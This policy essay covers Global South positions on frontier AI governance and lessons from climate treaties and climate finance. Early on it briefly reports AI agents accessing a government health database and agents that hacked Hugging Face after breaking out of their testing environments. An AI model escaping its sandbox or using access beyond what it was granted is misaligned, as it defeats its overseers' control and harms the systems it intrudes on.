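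That is a good argument against giving every state the same duties, but a weaker one against making the frontier states test their own developers' models, since this takes no inspectors away from Lagos or Dhaka. Much of the work also serves both purposes. An office that records AI incidents can record a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition as well as an attack by an AI agent. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia hosts no frontier developer, and a country with fewer security staff might not have noticed the access.

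The coalitions' demands overlap with those of people who worry about catastrophe. The coalitions invoke the precautionary principle, on which Druzin and colleagues based a duty to guard against human extinction. In a separate submission, *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks governments to agree on red lines and to work out how moratoria on unacceptable systems would operate. Xinhua reported that Bengio told the Security Council that the concentration of power was one of three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The coalitions also complain that power is concentrated in American and Chinese companies.

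Some African researchers argue that catastrophic AI risk is also a concern for the Global South. Cecil Abungu of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, and co-authors Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that Global South countries could considerably influence how the world governs it. They cited how developers build and use advanced models, and the role Southern coalitions have played in earlier multilateral negotiations. The computer scientist Chinasa Okolo called for more inclusive governance in *AI in the Global South* (2023) and also helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report. A pandemic started with AI's help would probably kill the most people where hospitals are weakest, so African governments have at least as much reason to worry about it as European ones.

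South Africa's government seems to agree. Its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Nkosi, said that AI could have a "devastating impact" without guardrails, citing rogue behaviour by AI systems and technology companies' own calls to slow down. *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) reports that he wanted the General Assembly to commit countries to a global framework.

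Nigeria's objection concerns fear of AI rather than the neglect of present harms. Vice President Kashim Shettima, who delivered President Bola Tinubu's speech, compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. The speech, printed in Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), blames much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people. The comparison works for misuse but not for loss of control, because a knife cannot act on its own, while the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had broken out of their testing environments. Nigeria's argument is stronger when it lists what AI could do for health care, education and farming, because delay there also does harm. But most of those uses do not depend on training ever more powerful systems as fast as possible.

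### Rules written without those they bind

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that since AI will affect every state, every state should have had a chance to shape the rules. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating. She also did not want them reduced to "mere users" of other people's technology, according to a Reuters report carried in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

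Their complaint has a factual basis. CAS Strategies' *2024 Global Action Forum* reproduces a count of the countries that were party to none of seven AI governance initiatives begun between 2019 and 2024, including the Bletchley Declaration and those of the OECD, G7 and G20.

| UN regional group | Countries party to none | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
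| Latin America and Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Total | 118 of 193 | 61% |

The choice of initiatives makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was. The count leaves out regional agreements and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) notes that all 193 UNESCO members adopted the recommendation. It is voluntary, but so are most of the initiatives in the sample.

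Excluding Global South countries from rule-making can make the rules worse as well as less legitimate. If people who speak only English write a safety test, it may miss a model's failures in Hausa or Bengali. A ministry with no specialists may be unable to meet an incident-reporting deadline that suits a ministry with 50. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for a real part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. It added that discussions of AI governance would be legitimate only if the Global South had an equal voice.

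The choice of forum matters too. Trisha Ray, then at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warned that developing countries that stay out of early debates risk being locked into terms set by a few powerful actors. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) recalls a draft Security Council resolution that would have made climate change part of conflict prevention. India voted against it, complaining that the process would exclude others and that treating climate change as a security matter would hide the lack of progress in climate talks. A similar complaint could be made about the Council's meeting on frontier AI, since the Council has only 15 members and both frontier states can veto its resolutions. In the speech in which it rejected paranoia, Nigeria also demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Council. *Afrique* (allAfrica, 2026) says French-speaking African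 leaders share a frustration that others still hold the right to make the rules.

However, waiting for every government to agree can leave all countries unprotected. If the United States and China agreed to slow their own developers, Barbados would be safer immediately, and it would gain nothing from a delay while the other 191 governments negotiated the wording. A state's claim to take part in negotiations is strongest when the rules bind it. The American-Chinese deal on incidents places duties on only two governments, so others have a claim to information about it but hardly to a veto. They would have a stronger claim to help negotiate Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, because it would bind every country that wanted advanced chips.

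Equal seats in the Global Dialogue address part of the complaint, but the states with the most compute can ignore its conclusions. Marie-Therese Png's *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions can include people while the arrangements that harm them continue. A better test of inclusion than equal seats is whether a Southern government's objection has ever changed a rule.

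### Pacing as gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must stay in control of AI and be able to limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. But he warned that if a few countries set the pace and use restrictions to hold others back, existing divides will widen and safety could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

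The history of coal and nuclear weapons gives developing countries reason to be suspicious, because in both cases the leading countries pressed ahead themselves before asking others to hold back. American and Chinese companies have trained frontier models without any international limit on compute. Company leaders who now support pacing include Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though Stokel-Walker reports that these three have not helped to work out the details. Their concern may be sincere, but a rule that kept out new competitors would still benefit their companies.

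The comparison with coal is imperfect. Countries needed energy to industrialise, but they can use AI in clinics and schools without training a frontier model, just as most countries fly aircraft they do not build. A frontier system is also equally dangerous whoever builds it. The leaders' head start may be unfair and may entitle latecomers to something in return, but it is a poor reason for more countries to take the same risk.

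A limit set at the same level for everyone would largely answer Dar's objection, whereas one with grandfathered exemptions would prove him right. Even equal rules might not be enough if frontier AI gave its owners military or scientific advantages that they refused to sell. Countries without it would then be in the same position as states that gave up nuclear weapons while others kept theirs.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies in line with its national goals. India hosts no frontier developer today, so a high cap would have little effect on it at first. But if the right he described has no exceptions, it rules out any cap that would later apply to an Indian company. Pakistan's position leaves more room for agreement because Pakistan objects only to unequal limits.

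### Data, labour and minerals

Responsibility for frontier AI looks different if it includes what happens before a model is trained. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who is working on a strategy with the African Union, defines colonialism as the control of resources, of knowledge and of the terms of exchange. In Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), Ndiaye argues that Africa faces all three again with AI. The civil society coalitions point to the badly paid workers who help train models, and to the minerals, land, energy and water that AI uses. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, gives a political example, describing how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections with a view to using them in the United States and Britain.

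The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, which records civil society's views of the Global Dialogue, describes AI's environmental footprint as structural and says its effects often fall on communities far from those who benefit most.

A charge based on training compute leaves out mining and paid labour. Including them would make the choice of start date matter more. Ignoring everything before the end of 2023 would remove little of a claim based on compute, but much more of a claim based on mining and paid labour, which have not grown nearly as fast.

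Unfair terms of exchange and the creation of risk are separate wrongs. An underpaid data worker in Nairobi would have a claim to better pay even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose one developer pays its workers well but skips its safety tests, while another underpays them and tests thoroughly. Under a single responsibility score, both might owe the same amount, although the first endangers everyone and the second has wronged identifiable people. Negotiators should keep the two claims separate, which would not reduce what is owed for past unfair exchange. Wages, royalties and compensation would address the unfair terms, and a separate charge would address the risk.

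Minerals are particularly hard to trace to AI. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals including cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and other devices. Frontier developers could be held responsible for only a small part of what Congolese miners have lost, and mining companies, battery makers and the officials who agreed to bad contracts would be responsible for the rest.

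The two governments that raised minerals in September mostly asked for better terms in future. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted more beneficiation, which means processing ore before exporting it. In a hypothetical example, a country that sells ore for $100 million might instead sell the refined metal for $250 million and keep the difference, minus the cost of refining. EFE's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026) reports that South Africa raised African control of these minerals together with an African role in AI rules. Minerals could give such governments some bargaining power that they lack in AI itself, if buyers cannot easily switch suppliers.

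### Access without capacity

The South Centre told the Global Dialogue that access to AI without the ability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". It worries that developing countries will depend on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on those countries' national data. It had warned of dependence on outside platforms, tools and models a year earlier in its *Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025).

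Camara writes in *Inclusion, données, expertises* that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data centres. The civil society coalitions say that American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of AI data centre capacity. Users also depend on few suppliers. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by RAND, an American research institute, which found that American language models received about 93 percent of visits to the main platforms in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6 percent. A hospital that builds its records system around one foreign model has little choice if the supplier raises its price or the supplier's government forbids the sale.

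The case for cheap access is still strong. Every country relies on some foreign technology, and a poor country that spends its budget on a second-rate national model might do better to buy a good foreign one and train more nurses. Millions of people can already use foreign chatbots, and a national model might take years to arrive.

The economic forecasts still support capacity-building, because most of the gains they project depend on things that a subscription to a foreign model does not supply. In the Reuters report, the World Bank said AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade, but only if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over the next decade under the right conditions. That is roughly 0.4 percent a year, a useful gain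 but far smaller than the one the World Bank described.

Countries can build AI capacity without each having a frontier model. The South Centre asked for staff and institutions that can test, evaluate and verify AI systems, for mandatory technology transfer with training, for compatible but not necessarily identical rules, and for money through a proposed global fund on AI. It recommended open-source AI because it makes users less dependent on one supplier. The civil society coalitions point out that even open models often run on privately owned infrastructure, so they want a public computing facility with a central hub and a network of research centres. It would be modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and open to researchers from developing countries.

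Such a facility would reduce dependence on companies but create dependence on whoever paid its running costs. An alternative is to make it easy to change suppliers by keeping public data in standard formats and hosting at least some models domestically. A country that can switch has some bargaining power even if it never builds a model. This applies to Chinese and American technology alike. Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but its complaint about gatekeeping would also apply to China if Beijing came to control its access to AI.

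### Reviving CBDR for AI

Ray proposed reviving common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in an updated form, but to address AI's effect on the climate rather than the safety of frontier systems. She found that 39.5 percent of the availability zones (groups of data centres) run by Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in the United States. Even in the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region, most data centres were in richer economies such as Japan and Singapore. She feared that powerful countries would write the standards for AI's emissions while developing countries became a dumping ground for those emissions.

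The Global Digital Justice Forum now treats CBDR as the basic norm for all AI governance. In their joint statement, the Forum and the Alliance argue that trade, tax and intellectual property rules move wealth from South to North, and ask for global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure in the South. This extends the principle from emissions to development. The broader principle still does not specify who should test frontier models, protect them from theft or slow their development.

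The old division between developed and developing countries would also fit AI badly. Climate agreements have treated China as a developing country, and on that basis China, one of the two frontier AI states, would owe less for AI safety than Portugal. The coalitions avoid this mistake when they name American and Chinese corporations together. An AI agreement would have to differentiate between countries by what they do and can afford now.

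Governments have been slower than scholars and campaigners to adopt the idea. Nigeria's speech calls for an energy transition that reflects "historical responsibility and capacity", and notes that Africa produces less than 4 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. The passage on AI, two paragraphs later, makes no such claim. This may be because demanding payment for the risks of AI means treating AI as a danger, which a government that wants technology investment may prefer not to do. Guterres also compared AI with climate change, but according to the Reuters report, he was arguing that developing countries deserve an equal voice on both.

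### Disagreement within the Global South

Some of these differences follow from what each country stands to lose. A compute cap could one day restrain an Indian company, but it would probably never restrain one in Barbados, so Barbados would gain protection while giving up almost nothing. It therefore makes sense that Jaishankar defends national models and Mottley asks for a say.

Unlike the others, Argentina objects to regulation itself. President Javier Milei objected that control over innovation would give some people the power "to limit what everyone else can create", and he promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Pakistan might accept a ceiling that applied equally to everyone, but Argentina would presumably reject any ceiling. Limited liability also conflicts with the responsibility principle, since victims would bear whatever damage a company did not pay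 for. If developers moved to Argentina to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, its neighbours would share the risk without having chosen it.

Governments and civil society groups in the same country can also want opposite things. A moratorium on spyware and remote biometric recognition would bind the police and security services that buy them, in the South as well as the North. A government may therefore call for a fairer world order at the United Nations while resisting civil society coalitions' demands at home. Capacity-building money could worsen this conflict if ministries received it without conditions, because they can use new computers and trained staff to monitor their critics as well as to test AI systems.

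## How climate negotiations divided obligations, 1992 to 2026

The Southern civil society groups that want AI governed by common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) are borrowing a principle that states have tried to apply to climate change for 34 years. Governments first used it to bind only rich countries, then switched to an arrangement in which every country chooses its own target. Neither arrangement kept the United States in or cut emissions enough.

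### A debt or a matter of means

States wrote two versions of the principle in 1992. The non-binding Rio Declaration bases the special responsibility of developed countries on the pressure their societies put on the environment and on the technology and money they command. Article 3 of the UN climate convention, a binding treaty, refers to "respective capabilities" and concludes that developed countries should take the lead, but it leaves out their greater contribution to the damage. In *Untangling the Gordian knot*, the Oxford lawyer Rajamani (2026) attributes the omission to negotiators being more cautious about a text that would bind them.

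Many developing countries still read the principle as recognising a debt for past emissions, much like the one Neumayer tried to calculate. The convention's preamble gives this reading some support because it notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past emissions, but it attaches no duty to that fact.

At Rio, the United States stated for the record that it accepted a leading role under the principle because of its wealth, experience and technical skill, but that it accepted no liability and no reduction in developing countries' obligations. It also proposed amendments to Article 3 that would have made the language guidance rather than a requirement, and prevented it from becoming customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

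The two readings imply very different obligations for Russia. The Soviet Union had been one of the world's largest emitters, so on one reading Russia owed a great deal. But Russia's economy shrank by more than a third in the 1990s, so on the other it could be asked for very little.

Negotiators got around the disagreement by listing countries in two annexes to the convention. Annex I named the developed countries and the formerly communist states of Europe, which were all supposed to limit their emissions. Annex II named the richer members of that group, which also had to help pay for action elsewhere. Any country on neither list counted as developing. Rajamani points out that the lists broadly matched the OECD's membership at the time, and that countries put themselves on the lists without agreed criteria. The parties had to review the lists by the end of 1998, but they could not move a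 country without its approval.

### Kyoto binds the listed countries

In Berlin in 1995, governments decided that the next treaty would set targets for the listed countries and add no new commitments for the others. In July 1997, before the talks were over, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from a coal state, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The Byrd–Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

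The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, failed the test on developing countries. It set binding targets only for 37 developed and formerly communist states and the European Union. Together they had to bring their emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, according to an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Negotiators had set aside Brazil's formula based on historical contributions, and they bargained over the individual targets instead. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 percent, and Japan and Canada 6 percent each. Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia was allowed to emit 8 percent more than in 1990.

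President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, saying it exempted most of the world's population, including China and India, and would damage the American economy.

The protocol could take effect only if the listed countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced about 36 percent. After it refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had produced 17 percent. Russia used this leverage to win European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization, then ratified. The protocol came into force in February 2005.

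Canada did ratify, but its emissions rose, and in December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. Withdrawing cost much less. Under the protocol's rules, a country that overshot its limit by 100 million tonnes would have its allowance for the next period reduced by 130 million, but a country with no target in that period had no allowance to lose. Barrett's work on self-enforcing treaties would lead us to expect this weakness.

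The countries that stayed in met their targets for 2008 to 2012, although several had to buy credits abroad. The collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe had made the group's total easy to reach. Governments then agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, for which Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets. Countries ratified the amendment so slowly that it came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

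### The frozen list

While the listed countries argued over a few percentage points, the largest changes in emissions occurred in countries not on the list. The table gives rounded estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, based on data from the Global Carbon Project, an international research network.

| | China, 1992 | China, 2024 | United States, 1992 | United States, 2024 |
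|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions, billion tonnes | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Share of world annual emissions | 12% | 32% | 23% | 13% |
| Share of all emissions to date | 6% | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| Tonnes per person | 2.3 | 8.7 | 20 | 14 |
| Category under the convention | Developing | Developing | Developed | Developed |

China went from emitting half as much as the United States to emitting two and a half times as much, but its category under the convention never changed. South Korea and Mexico were also still classed as developing countries after joining the OECD in the 1990s. Qatar, whose emissions per person are among the highest in the world, stayed in the same category as states such as Chad. Governments made few changes to the annexes, and each needed the consent of the country concerned. Turkey, for example, obtained its removal from the list of countries that had to pay.

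A hypothetical example shows how a treaty can lose effect when its list of countries with obligations is never updated. Suppose that listed countries emit 60 units a year and the others emit 40. The listed countries then cut their emissions by 5 percent, to 57, while the others' emissions grow by half, to 60. Every country has kept its promises, but the world total has risen from 100 to 117, and the treaty now covers less than half of it. Another 5 percent cut by the listed countries would lower the total by only 2.4 percent.

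The table also shows that both sides of the dispute can cite accurate figures. China's share of all emissions to date is still well below the American share, and so are its emissions per person, so a Chinese negotiator who treats past emissions as a debt can argue that the old categories remain roughly right for those two countries. An American negotiator who looks at annual emissions or current means will call those categories absurd. For developing countries as a whole, the case for a debt remains strong. Rajamani cites the ICJ's figures for 1850 to 2019, in which developed countries produced 57 percent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, three developing regions 28 percent, and the least developed countries 0.4 percent. But the Court also notes that about 42 percent of human emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came after 1990, and a list drawn up in 1992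 could not take account of them.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was supposed to produce a successor to Kyoto. Developed countries wanted the large developing economies to take on obligations, while developing countries wanted to keep the division between listed and unlisted states. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short political accord under which countries would submit their own pledges. A few governments objected to a deal made without them, and the conference only "took note" of it.

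The pledges that followed were hard to compare. The United States offered to cut its emissions by 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020. China offered to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent over the same period. If China's economy tripled in that time, its total emissions would rise by 65 percent even with the 45 percent cut. But large developing countries had now stated targets internationally, which the Kyoto Protocol had not required them to do.

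Negotiators took years to find wording for CBDR that both sides could accept. The 2011 decision to negotiate a new agreement didn't mention the principle. In November 2014 the United States and China announced their climate targets together, and soon afterwards a conference in Lima restored the principle with the added phrase "in the light of different national circumstances". According to Rajamani, each side could interpret the phrase in its own way. The United States could say that a country's duties would now change as it developed, while China and India could say that nothing had changed, because capabilities had always evolved.

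The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept this phrase and dropped the annexes. It still refers to developed and developing countries but does not define them, so countries can decide which they are. Every party must submit a "nationally determined contribution", its plan for limiting emissions, every five years. Each new plan should go further than the last, and developed countries should continue to take the lead. Shortly before the agreement was adopted, American delegates found that this last clause, on developed countries' targets, read "shall". They had it changed to "should" because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

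The ICJ has since confirmed that a state has a binding duty to prepare and submit a plan, and that effort alone does not fulfil this duty. The state must also make its best efforts to carry out the plan, but it does not automatically break the law by missing its own target.

The main gain from the Paris Agreement was wider participation. More than 180 countries had submitted plans by the end of the Paris conference, compared with fewer than 40 that had binding targets under Kyoto. In exchange, nobody was given the job of deciding whether a country's plan is enough. Galvao Ferreira notes in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* that the agreement has no mechanism for reviewing the adequacy or fairness of an individual contribution. Countries have to explain why they consider their plans fair, but they choose the indicators. The global stocktake, held every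 five years, assesses only collective progress, so it does not determine whether any particular country is falling short.

The world is far short of its goal of holding warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that it was no longer possible to stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. According to its summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions would have to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to limit the overshoot and return to 1.5°C by 2100. About two thirds of countries have submitted new national plans, which would reduce emissions by 11 to 15 percent if governments carried them out in full.

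Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives these estimates of warming by 2100:

| If governments | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue with current policies | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C |
| Meet every target they have announced | 1.9°C |

The pledges are therefore too weak to meet the 1.5°C goal even if countries fully comply, and countries are also falling short of them. Under Kyoto, by contrast, the countries that remained bound by their targets met them, but too few countries had targets.

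Defenders of the Paris Agreement can reply that the outlook has improved since governments adopted it, when Climate Action Tracker expected the policies then in place to lead to about 3.6°C of warming. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the agreement. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but also reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Climate Action Tracker also says that collective action has essentially stalled for five years, which is hard to reconcile with a system designed to make each round of plans stronger than the last.

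### The World Court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state for which Rajamani acted as counsel. The opinion was unanimous but is not legally binding.

The Court accepted both readings in the oldest dispute about CBDR. It held that the principle reflects a need to share the burdens of climate action equitably, considering states' historical and current contributions to emissions as well as their present capabilities and circumstances. Rajamani regards the link to historical contributions as a significant step, because governments had kept it out of the treaties. Their joint decisions mention "historical responsibility" only once, in 2010, when the Mexican chair of the talks presented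 a finished text for governments to accept or reject as a whole.

The Court also held that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static" and depends on its current circumstances. It described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed. In between are states that have advanced considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act. Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected that this middle group, which she counted at 110 states, had no basis in the treaties and no credible criteria. Rajamani agrees that the group lacks criteria but replies that the original lists had none either.

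The opinion is less helpful to anyone seeking payment. The Court held that CBDR creates no new obligations and only guides the interpretation of existing ones. It left the polluter-pays principle out of its list of applicable guiding principles. A post on Columbia Law School's climate law blog criticizes the opinion for accepting differentiated obligations without specifying how to quantify them.

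The Court relied more on capability in applying customary law. States have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) explains that the test is whether a state took sufficient care, not whether it prevented the harm. More capable states must meet a more demanding standard. The Court did not say whether a state that has emitted more must also take more care. Three judges criticised its treatment of CBDR as too timid, while two others, Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland, warned that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

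National courts may make more use of these ideas than UN conferences do. In the 2019 Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Galvao Ferreira finds that a growing number of courts consider whether a government is doing its "fair share". But court orders work only where governments obey their own courts, and they can't settle how different countries' shares should fit together.

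### Departures and deadlock

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump took it out in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined within months. Trump began a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That same month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention. A state can leave the convention one year after giving formal notice, which would end both its common and its differentiated duties under it.

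The other governments have continued to meet, with limited results. At COP30, the annual UN climate conference, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, they could not agree to include a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels in the main decision. The Brazilian presidency pursued the roadmap as a voluntary initiative instead. A year later, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overarching decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance.

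Participants disagree about who was to blame for the collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, hold the EU responsible for insisting on the fossil fuel roadmap after many developing countries had accepted a text they disliked. Their account comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to those countries' governments, and relies partly on unnamed sources. It also shows that the South was divided, because some small island and least developed states sided with the EU. These states have contributed almost nothing to climate change and have the most to lose from it, so they have less reason than a large emitter to defend the old categories.

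The conference's presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But Chatterjee and Kung report that these did not include guidance on what national contributions should contain. Governments are still arguing about how to describe the duties they choose for themselves, eleven years after the Paris Agreement.

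### Which lessons carry over to AI

The clearest lesson is to avoid fixed lists of states. An AI agreement that named the states with the heaviest duties, and let each of them veto any change, would probably go out of date much faster than the climate annexes did. It would be better to attach duties to an activity, so that the rules automatically cover any state whose developers train systems above an agreed level of capability or compute.

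The choice of trigger would still matter. If Kyoto had bound every country that emitted more than 7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, it would have covered China from the early 2010s without renegotiation. But France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, would have had no target for most or all of the period. A trigger for AI should determine who is subject to the rules, and a good safety record should not exempt anyone.

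Accounts differ on how much damage the frozen list did. The Senate's vote suggests that the list ruled out American membership, and Bush gave the exemption of China and India as a reason for leaving Kyoto. But the Senate also objected to cost in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, and the United States later left the Paris Agreement twice, even though China had to submit a plan under it and the United States could write its own. The list gave American opponents a good argument, but the record doesn't show that a better list would have kept the United States in Kyoto.

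Periodic reviews that assess only collective progress almost certainly let individual states avoid scrutiny. Five years between reviews would also be far too long for AI, because frontier training compute has been growing so fast. An AI agreement would need reviews at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident, and the reviewers would have to be able to name states that had fallen short.

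It is much less certain that governments would accept such reviews. The parties to the Paris Agreement deliberately limited them, and a stricter agreement might have had fewer members. Reviews of frontier AI development could be easier to agree on because they would initially concern only a few states, but the risk of exposing commercial and military secrets could make agreement harder.

Self-chosen duties are the most disputed part of the record. Supporters say they brought in nearly every country, which binding targets had failed to do, and that warming projections have fallen. Critics point to the gap between the plans and the goal. Whichever side is right about climate change, the method suits some AI duties better than others. Countries can partly make up for one another's shortfalls in cutting carbon. Frontier safety is closer to a weakest-link good, because a careful developer cannot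 make up for a dangerous model that someone else releases. States could reasonably choose their own plans for training regulators or setting up incident offices, and the Paris experience suggests many would. Minimum standards for testing and securing frontier models should not be left to each host state. A promise by one frontier state to do whatever it considers fair also gives the other little reason to slow down.

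Parties to the climate convention have never agreed on rules for voting on substantive decisions, so a few determined governments can block a text that most would accept. Russia has asked for consensus in the UN's dialogue on AI, which could allow the same blocking. Majority voting would not necessarily work better, because an outvoted frontier state could leave. Losing the United States or China would weaken an agreement to limit frontier AI far more than losing the United States has weakened the Paris Agreement. For frontier limits, it therefore makes more sense to start with terms that both countries accept than with a text that every government can sign.

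## How climate money was promised and paid

The climate convention obliged the richer countries it listed to help pay for action elsewhere, but it set no amount. Developed countries first agreed on a figure at the Copenhagen conference in 2009, when they promised to "mobilise" $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Mobilising covered grants, loans and any private investment that public money helped to attract. Governments later extended the promise to 2025.

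The OECD has tracked the total since 2015. *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (OECD, 2024) reports that donors first met the goal in 2022, two years late. *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (OECD, 2026) puts the total at $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. But in the charity Oxfam's latest analysis, *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) estimate that donors' real financial effort in 2024 was between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion, at most about a third of the reported amount.

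### What a loan is worth

Most of the gap comes from loans. They made up 73 percent of public climate finance in 2023 and 67 percent in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). Donors usually report a loan at face value, the full sum lent, although the borrower has to pay it back. Kowalzig and colleagues count only the part that the lender gives away:

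grant equivalent = face value − present value of expected repayments

Present value accounts for money due in ten years being worth less than money today. Suppose a government lends $100 million at 1 percent interest to build a road in a lower-middle-income country. The borrower pays $1 million a year for ten years and then returns the $100 million. The lender borrows at 4 percent and adds 1 percentage point for the risk of default, so it discounts the repayments at 5 percent. At that rate the repayments are worth $69.1 million today, so the lender has in effect given away $30.9 million.

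The result depends heavily on the discount rate. The OECD's standard method for aid loans uses 7 percent for a country at this income level, which Oxfam considers too high because donors can borrow more cheaply. If the road is mainly for transport and flood protection is a secondary aim, donors could also count anywhere from 30 to 100 percent of the project as climate finance.

| How a donor could count the same loan | Amount |
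|---|---|
| Face value | $100 million |
| Grant equivalent at the OECD's 7 percent | $42.1 million |
| Grant equivalent at the lender's own 5 percent | $30.9 million |
| The same, counting 30 percent of the road as climate action | $9.3 million |

If the interest rate were 6 percent instead of 1 percent, the lender could expect a profit of $7.7 million and still report $100 million. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that in 2024 the World Bank's main lending arm for middle-income countries could expect a small profit on its climate loans, after allowing for its own borrowing costs and the risk of default. Counting loans at face value also gives donors a reason to prefer them to grants. A donor willing to give up $31 million can report $31 million by making a grant or $100 million by making the 1 percent loan.

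Oxfam's estimate also has limits. It counts private investment as zero, though the 2009 promise included it and donors mobilised $30.5 billion of it in 2024, according to OECD data. A country building a solar farm needs the whole $100 million at the start, and a cheap loan that it can repay from electricity sales may suit it well. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures follow the method donors agreed on. But grant equivalents come much closer to measuring who bears the cost of dealing with climate change. Loans are also a poor way to pay for sea walls, which earn no income to repay them. Adaptation received only a quarter of the total in 2024, and low-income countries received $9.6 billion, less than in 2022.

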